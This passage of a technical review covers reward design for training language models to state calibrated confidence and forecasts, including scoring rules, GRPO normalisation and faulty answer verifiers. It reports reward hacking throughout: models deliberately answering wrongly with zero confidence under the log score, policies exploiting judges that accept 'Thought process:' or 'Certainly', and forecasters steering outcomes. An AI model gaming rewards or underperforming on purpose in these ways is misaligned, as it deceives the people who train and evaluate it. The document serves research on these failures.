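Selective failure was clearer in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On easy questions from the altered HotpotQA, its accuracy was 66.6% with the right-or-wrong reward, 64.9% with the double Brier loss and 62.8% with the log score. On hard questions it was 21.3%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Tan and colleagues warn that selective failure is easy to miss, because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model learns to fail on a subset of questions. Their DeepMath results for Qwen3 are harder to interpret, because many outputs broke the required format and because the right-or-wrong reward, which can't cause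 this kind of hacking, gave one of the lowest accuracies.

Calibration metrics alone would have ranked the damaged models higher. On the altered HotpotQA, the smaller model trained with the log score had an ECE of 0.02, a Brier score of 0.04 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. With the RLCR reward, the figures were 0.06, 0.20 and 0.75. But the model trained with the log score answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 41.7% for the one trained with RLCR. A model that gets nearly every answer wrong can easily be well calibrated by reporting low confidence. The average RLCR reward, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score, ranks the two models correctly, at 0.05 for the log score and 0.21 for RLCR.

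By the end of training, the smaller model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When both relevant paragraphs are missing, many users would prefer that to a guess. Tan and colleagues don't settle whether a model should say that it lacks information or guess with low confidence. But the log score's effect is hard to defend as caution, because it also cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on questions whose relevant paragraphs were all present.

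Damani and colleagues had also looked for this behaviour, with mixed results. In a toy task, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options. The model could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Trained with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. But when they trained the same model on their own altered HotpotQA questions with the log score, it still answered 59.5% of the unaltered test questions correctly, compared with 62.1% when trained with the Brier score.

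They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The two groups also used different training settings, and Tan and colleagues prompted their smaller model to maximise its score. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Non-hackable schemes all make the honest report the best one, but they differ in how heavily they penalise a misjudgement. Under the RLCR reward, stating c when the true chance is p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², whether c is too high or too low. If v(c) is larger at high confidence, overstatement loses more reward than understatement, so a model that is unsure of its own chances does better to report low. Tan and colleagues define a range of schemes running from the right-or-wrong reward, through RLCR, to the Brier-log hybrid, with a number k setting where a scheme falls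 in that range.

The first two columns of figures below give the penalty for stating 0.7 or 0.3 when the true chance is 0.5. The others give the smaller model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Scheme | Cost of stating 0.7 | Cost of stating 0.3 | BigMath | DeepMath | Altered HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
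| Overconfidence, k = 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Overconfidence, k = 4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RLCR reward | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Underconfidence, k = 4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The models whose rewards most favoured overconfidence were the most overconfident, as the theory predicts. Around the middle of the range, the differences were small and didn't follow the predicted order. On the altered HotpotQA, every model remained overconfident, including those whose reward penalised overstatement more heavily.

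The hybrid also had a drawback that the theorem doesn't cover. Its overall accuracy on DeepMath was 26%, compared with 42% for the right-or-wrong reward and 41% for RLCR, although it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. A likely reason is that, at low confidence, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is even smaller than under RLCR. At a confidence of 0.2, a right answer earns only 0.22 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.40 under RLCR. The model's accuracy on DeepMath was only 16% when reinforcement learning began.

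### Clipping the log score

A developer can make the log score finite by clipping, which treats any confidence below a small number ε as ε and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. All confidences within either margin then get the same score, which matters little if ε is small. But clipping removes the incentive to answer wrongly only if the bonus for a right answer covers the largest remaining penalty. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the lowest value corresponded to a probability of 1/202. At that confidence, a right answer scored ln 201, or about 5.3 points, lower than a wrong one before the bonus. The log score was therefore already bounded in the runs that collapsed, but the bonus of 1 was far too small to cover this difference.

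They then multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and kept the bonus at 1. At the lowest confidence, the reward was 0 for a right answer and about −0.001 for a wrong one, so answering wrongly on purpose no longer had an advantage. Accuracy on each of the ten question sets was within 1.2 percentage points of that achieved with the right-or-wrong reward. Calibration was somewhat worse than with the RLCR reward, with an ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.06 on the altered HotpotQA.

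### Fixing the answer before scoring the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used a clipped log score without any bonus for right answers. It avoids the exploit by separating the answer from the confidence. The model first writes its answer, which becomes a fixed part of the input. The model then states its confidence, and PPO rewards only the confidence tokens. At that point, the model can no longer change the answer whose correctness it is predicting.

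Confidence is a whole number from 0 to 10, and ε is 0.001. Tan and colleagues prove that on a scale this coarse, the best report under a proper rule is one of the two allowed values on either side of the true chance that the answer is right. Under the log score, a wrong answer loses 6.9 points at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 points at a confidence of 9, before rescaling, so stating 10 is better than stating 9 only if the answer is at least 98% likely to be right.

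The researchers trained five open models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and compared each with its original version using the same prompt.

| Results on TriviaQA | ECE before | ECE after | Area under ROC curve before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 66.6% | 65.0% |
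| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 66.9% | 68.3% |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before, so the lower ECE didn't come only from lower confidence overall. A separate classifier trained on Llama 3's internal activations had a similar ECE, 0.02, but a smaller area under the ROC curve, 0.82. Leng and colleagues' two repairs to preference training had much worse ECEs, 0.33 and 0.36.

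Some of the skill carried over to other kinds of questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the area under the curve rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, the researchers trained a separate model, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08.

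Separating the two steps means that the reward never favours a wrong answer, but training can still change the answers because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that the separation ensures that training doesn't affect the correctness of answers. In the five comparisons, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, with no consistent direction. The reward also doesn't encourage better answers, so a developer who wants higher accuracy has to train for it separately or use a joint reward that passes the test at zero confidence.

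## Training forecasters on how events turn out

A model that forecasts an election is given the question, so it can't earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Researchers can therefore use a strictly proper score as the whole reward, with no bonus for right answers. To avoid waiting months for each result, they train on questions whose outcomes are already known and show the model only information available before a chosen forecast date.

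### Learning from resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. For each question, they picked a random date before the question was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the output contained no usable probability. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

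The most accurate version used ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from each reward instead of comparing samples within a group. The researchers also added about 100,000 automatically generated questions to its training set and combined seven of its forecasts for each test question.

| Results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
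| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

They also simulated a one-share bet on every test question, buying "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and "no" if it was below, and adding one cent per share for costs. The ReMax model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can make money against a more accurate market if it is right often enough when the two disagree. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Where the market was confident, the bets did no better than chance. They assumed that a share was always for sale within a cent of the last quoted price.

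In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 forecasting questions, none written by humans, with the log score as the reward. They took a news archive up to a given date, generated questions about what would happen next, and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determine the outcomes from later news.

On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. A model of the same generation with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training. On 500 generated questions, the trained model's Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198. Before training, however, the model did only about as well on the Metaculus questions as answering 50% to everything, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score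 of −0.69. Its log score was −0.72. Some of the gain probably came from removing unjustified confidence rather than from better insight into events.

### Agents that search for evidence

In both studies, the model worked from evidence selected by others. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find its own. On each forecast date, the agent can search a news archive, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability to every possible outcome. The archive returns only articles dated on or before that day. The agent forecasts the same event on several dates. The reward for each forecast is its negative Brier score, based on the final outcome, with a penalty for malformed output.

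The training set had 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. The model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. The tests used 230 later Polymarket events and 343 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Accuracy on Polymarket events | Brier score | Brier score on FutureX |
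|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Part of this gain may come from more varied data, since the single-date version was trained on only about a quarter as many combinations of event and date. Letting the agent carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, possibly because it got no reward for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

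Ye and colleagues also proved that the objective stays proper when the agent chooses its own evidence. Take a yes-or-no event on one date. Let p be the probability supported by everything in the archive, h the probability supported by what the agent found, and q the probability it reports. Averaged over questions, the expected Brier loss is

average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − h)² + average of (h − q)².

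The first term is the loss of an ideal forecaster who has read everything, and the agent can't change it. The second term measures missing evidence, and the third measures misreporting. No cross term appears because h is the average of p over all situations that look the same to the agent.

Suppose an unread article would justify a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Without the article, the best forecast is 0.7. An agent that reports 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.17 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. It can remove the 0.04 by finding the article and reporting the probability it justifies, or the 0.01 by reporting 0.7 without it. The same argument holds for the forecast made on each date. Because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores, one outcome can be used to score many forecasts even though they aren't independent.

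The proof assumes that the agent reads no information from after the forecast date, and that its report reflects no knowledge of the outcome beyond what the evidence supports. A model that memorised the result during its original training breaks the second assumption.

To measure the two kinds of improvement separately, Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to several models that had no search tools. The trained agent's articles lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Some of this improvement didn't depend on the articles, because the trained model still scored 0.035 better when neither model had any.

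### Comparisons with people and markets

The Polymarket price was more accurate than every model in the 2025 study, and newer models were also behind the crowd. Ye and colleagues compared the newer models' log scores with the crowd's on the same date, using events from March to May 2026. On a geometric average, AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about 67% of the probability that the crowd gave it, compared with about 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% for the untrained GLM model. These agents could search only an archive of English-language news, while the crowd could use any source. The comparison left out models released later in 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

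The comparison with individual people is less clear. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that systems that retrieve and reason about news have approached the accuracy of human forecasters on selected sets of questions. They decline to rank systems across papers because benchmark papers often omit important details of how the agents worked. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a score of 0.19 on one set may reflect more skill than 0.15 on another.

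### How GRPO's normalisation undoes a proper score

A strictly proper reward can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO samples a group of forecasts for each question, and they all share one outcome. Suppose the forecasts cluster around x, and one of them is slightly higher, at x + d. If the event happens, that forecast's Brier reward is about 2(1 − x)d above the group average. If it doesn't, the reward is about 2xd below the average. For an event with probability p, the average advantage of the higher forecast is therefore

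p × 2(1 − x)d − (1 − p) × 2xd = 2(p − x)d.

This is positive when the forecasts are too low and negative when they are too high, so they settle at p.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the forecasts have standard deviation s, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − x)s when the event happens and 2xs when it doesn't. The division cancels the factors that depended on x, and the average advantage becomes

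p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s.

The current forecast x has cancelled out. If p is above one half, a higher forecast always has the advantage, so training pushes the forecasts towards 1. If p is below one half, training pushes them towards 0. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome gives the same incentive. The log score has the same problem because its factors, 1/x and 1/(1 − x), cancel in the same way.

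If an honest forecast is 0.9, the event should happen nine times for every time it doesn't. The upward and downward pushes on the forecast then balance only if each failure pushes nine times as hard as each success. The Brier score has this ratio, but the division removes it by making each failure push only as hard as each success.

The table gives the exact figures for a group of three forecasts when the true probability is 0.7.

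| Forecast | Advantage if yes | If no | Average | Divided, if yes | Divided, if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −1.29 | +1.19 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +1.15 | −1.25 | +0.43 |

Without the division, only the honest forecast has a positive average advantage. With it, 0.8 has the largest.

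Ye and colleagues derived a general version for large groups and any number of outcomes. The division pushes the forecast towards a distorted probability, proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. For tightly clustered yes-or-no forecasts, this multiplies the true odds by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.7, training pushes it towards 0.84. Once it reaches 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

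Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found the effect in experiments. They split 10,000 simulated questions into 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes", and rewarded a minimal model with the log score. With standard GRPO, the forecast for every category moved to the lowest or highest value allowed, 0.01 or 0.99. The model was right 75.1% of the time while stating 99% confidence, so its ECE was 0.239. When GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, ECE was 0.002 and accuracy was the same. PPO, which doesn't use this division either, was also well calibrated.

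They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, which had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern on Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Removing the division caused other problems, such as gibberish and switching between English and Chinese, which they reduced with penalties.

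In AlphaBet's ablation, the final Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of this gap came from unusable forecasts, of which there were 121 in the run with division and three in the other, but the difference remained significant when Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts. Accuracy, or how often the outcome rated most likely occurred, did not differ significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the worsening in Brier score.

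### Noise from single outcomes

One event reveals little about the quality of a forecast, whereas a program can check whether a single mathematics answer is right. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.7 has a Brier loss 0.01 lower on average than one who says 0.6. On a single question, the first forecaster's loss is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't. It takes over 300 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

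Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), tested how random outcomes affect training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model's reward depended on its distance from the right answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, tossed a coin with that bias, and scored the model against 0 or 100 depending on the result. After 512 examples, the model solved about 75% of problems in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the right format solved about 67.5%, so the noisy reward worked slightly worse than a reward with no information about the answers.

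The noise may not be the only cause, because Levy used GRPO with the standard-deviation division, which would push an answer of 60 towards 100 even with unlimited data. A note added to the thesis in October 2026 says that the division weakens its outcome-based results, including an experiment on real events in which the models ended up forecasting 50% for every question.

Levy got better results by replacing outcomes with current Polymarket prices. After training on about 500 questions, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A price is much less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained on prices gets the highest reward by matching the market, including its mistakes. Training on outcomes doesn't limit a model to the market's accuracy, and the two studies by Turtel's group got useful results this way with 5,000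 to 110,000 questions.

### Leaked answers and skewed questions

A model can appear to forecast well because it has already seen the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, where the evidence contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome in its original training. Leakage inflates test scores, but it can do more harm in training. If some articles reveal the outcome, a proper scoring rule gives the highest reward for finding them and reporting near certainty. A model that learns to do this may be badly overconfident about events that haven't happened yet.

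To prevent parametric leakage, Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after GLM-4.5-Air's public release. This is safer than relying on a developer's stated knowledge cutoff, as *Future-as-Label* does, because data from after that cutoff can enter training without the developer noticing.

Feature leakage is harder to rule out, because a web page may have the wrong date or an editor may have updated it. For their 2025 test set, Turtel and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to flag headlines containing information that nobody should have known at the time, and removed the affected questions. When the label is a market price, the price can also leak. Levy found the price or a close figure in 8 of 1,024 news summaries, and calculated that these leaks could explain at most 0.04 of the 0.2 to 0.3 gap between the trained models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

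Selecting only resolved questions can also reveal answers. Suppose that in June a researcher collects resolved questions of the form "Will the minister resign by December?" These probably resolved "yes", because they usually can't resolve "no" until December. A model trained on them would learn to predict resignations too often. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions originally scheduled to close before they built the set.

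Training with a proper score teaches a model to give calibrated probabilities on its training questions, but they may not be calibrated on later questions that differ from those. Bereket and Leskovec, for example, built their gene dataset with equal numbers of strong and negligible effects, although strong effects are rare. If only 5% of effects in a real experiment were strong, a forecast of 50% that was calibrated on the balanced data would have to be lowered to about 5%.

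### Contests and floors

A contest that rewards only first place gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even if it ranks them by a proper score. Suppose eleven people forecast ten events, each with a true chance of 0.7. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a one in eleven chance of winning the random draw that breaks the tie. If one of them changes a single forecast to 1.0, her expected Brier loss on that event rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but she wins outright if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%.

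A training method that keeps only the best-scoring sample for each question creates the same contest. If an event has a 0.7 chance, the best-scoring sample is the highest forecast 70% of the time and the lowest the rest of the time, so the model learns to imitate its most extreme forecasts. GRPO without division by the standard deviation avoids this because its updates still depend on how much the scores differ.

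A floor on the log score, which the Brier score doesn't need, can also favour certainty. AlphaBet's log-score runs applied a floor of 0.001 only to the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A model that reports 100% therefore loses nothing when the event happens and 6.9 points when it doesn't. For any event more than about 99.7% likely, reporting 100% has a better expected score than reporting the true probability. *Future-as-Label* clipped the forecast itself at 0.001 and 0.999, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating.

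### When the forecast changes the event

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption fails if, for example, savers withdraw their money because a newspaper predicts a bank run. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the event's probability once the forecast is announced. They treat fixed points as the honest forecasts and ask whether proper scoring rules favour them.

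Usually they don't. Suppose that the chance of a bank run is 0.3 plus half of the published forecast.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast is 0.6, but announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss. That announcement is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected loss, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which subtracts 0.08. If the chance of a run were 0.2 plus half of the forecast, the honest forecast would be 0.4 and the one with the lowest expected loss would be 0.

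Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where the forecast influences the event and the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the event's probability once the forecast has been made, unless the forecast is at the edge of the range. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. If raising the forecast by 10 points raises the event's probability by one point, the error is at most 5 points, because no forecast is more than 50 points from one half.

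The three training studies avoid the problem because their events were over before training began. All the samples for a question are scored against the same outcome, so no sample is rewarded for changing it. The risk arises when a developer publishes forecasts and rewards the model based on what happens afterwards.

Several remedies change the scoring rule. Chan (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022) constructed a simple class of rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error on such events as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules penalise the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a forecaster trained on them might do poorly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error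 arbitrarily small.

Training can instead treat the outcome's probability as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then measure the new probability and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast of 0 leads to a 0.3 chance of a run. The next forecast is 0.3, which leads to 0.45, then 0.525, approaching the honest forecast of 0.6. This removes the reward for steering the event, but if there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches, and some may be much worse for the bank than others.

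Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. If a forecast affects an epidemic only through the government's decision on social distancing, separate forecasts for each decision can be correct whatever the government does. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary proper scores can still reward lying about the option that nobody takes. Suppose that one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and that a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first project and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first project only 20% and is honest about the second, the manager picks the second and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because the first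 project doesn't go ahead.

One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen project turns out, with a small proper score added for accuracy. This works if the projects differ enough in expected value. Their other solution is to estimate the unavoidable part of the Brier loss, p(1 − p), and subtract it, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager towards a more predictable project. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it cannot be made for a one-off event such as a particular election.

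## Answer checkers and proof checkers in mathematics

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, whereas the outcome of a forecast depends partly on luck, so in principle a single check can establish whether a model's answer is right. To do this, a verifier has to find the answer in a page of free text and determine whether it means the same as the one in the answer key. Verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

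### How a verifier marks an answer

Most verifiers work in three steps. They extract the final answer, which is easiest if the prompt tells the model to put it in a box. They normalise it, for example by deleting spaces and rewriting different notations for a fraction in one form. Then they compare it with the reference answer. A rule-based verifier may compare the two as text, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and then as formulas, using computer algebra to test whether their difference simplifies to zero. If the reference is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, the text comparison fails but the numerical one succeeds. A model-based verifier uses a language model to judge whether the response agrees with the reference. It can match 180 minutes to 3 hours, which a rule-based verifier can't do unless somebody has written a rule for units.

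Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used rule-based verifiers. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites it was meant to handle, and the strictest accepted 53.8%. The strictest was Hugging Face's math-verify library in one of two settings, which disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the library's default setting, 93% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. One verifier also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

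Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for real answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured those rates on the output of a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When three rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was right over 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. That share was 78% on a harder dataset and below 60% on general science questions. It was also lower for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit from *TinyV* (2025) in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right. *TinyV* traces such errors mainly to ordinary words in the response or the answer key.

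Adding a language model can recover many of these answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of right answers accepted from 84% to 92%. But model-based verifiers also tend to accept more wrong answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models grade ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the words "Thought process:", against real questions and reference answers. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

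The researchers discovered the fault when a training run collapsed. The policy had learned to write only an opening phrase of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge kept accepting. To repair the judge, they retrained a smaller model on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses and still agreed closely with human markers.

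### When errors do no harm

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a policy answers correctly with probability a, its expected reward is

a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a.

If a checker has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9, a policy with 60% accuracy has an expected reward of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.56. At 70% accuracy, the expected reward is 0.645. Higher accuracy still increases the expected reward, as long as TPR is greater than FPR and the chance of a checker error doesn't depend on how the model writes its answer.

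The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The last row comes from a different set of answers, in which the wrong ones were artificially altered.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | TPR − FPR | Expected reward at 60% accuracy | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
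| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The language model gives the highest rewards but distinguishes least between a policy with 60% accuracy and one with 80%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how such errors affect GRPO. After normalisation, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by (TPR − FPR)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with 60% accuracy, the difference is 1.71, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier. If TPR is greater than FPR, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero during training. If the two are equal, the reward favours neither right nor wrong answers on average, and if TPR is smaller, training makes the model worse.

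With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so ten times as many steps cut the errors tenfold instead of a hundredfold. This analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which can stop the policy from improving before the errors approach zero. It also assumes that the model sometimes finds a right answer, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

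The conclusion changes if the verifier accepts one kind of response 80% of the time, whatever its content. A policy that writes only such responses earns an average reward of 0.80, while honest work at 60% accuracy still earns 0.56. Honest work earns more only when accuracy is above 88%. A test before training could easily miss the problem if such responses are rare, as with the marker whose bug affected one output in a thousand.

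### Training with faulty verifiers

Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the formula. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which makes TPR 0.6 and FPR 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, where the formula predicts slower learning.

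Errors that depend on the response can do more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where they could compute the true reward exactly, and built faults into the verifier. In one run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and otherwise solved the problems much as before. Its accuracy stopped rising at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier, because once nearly every response earned the reward, the model had nothing left to learn from.

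With "python" as the accepted word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model began writing Python code and making up its output, which usually led to wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a rewarded phrase was before training and whether responses containing it tended to be right.

In another experiment, one verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and a second accepted close answers on only one side of it. The second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced a worse model, because training pushed the model's answers consistently towards that side. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors harm the trained model.

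Wrongly rejecting answers usually only delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen improved at arithmetic after learning to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, kept answering in English and got past the language detector by repeating words.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step prevented most of the harm from faults like "Certainly". For "python", preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

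Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of damage, which the policy can't avoid by changing its style. Zhu and Kang (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the keys helped; formulas that correct the update for a known error rate didn't.

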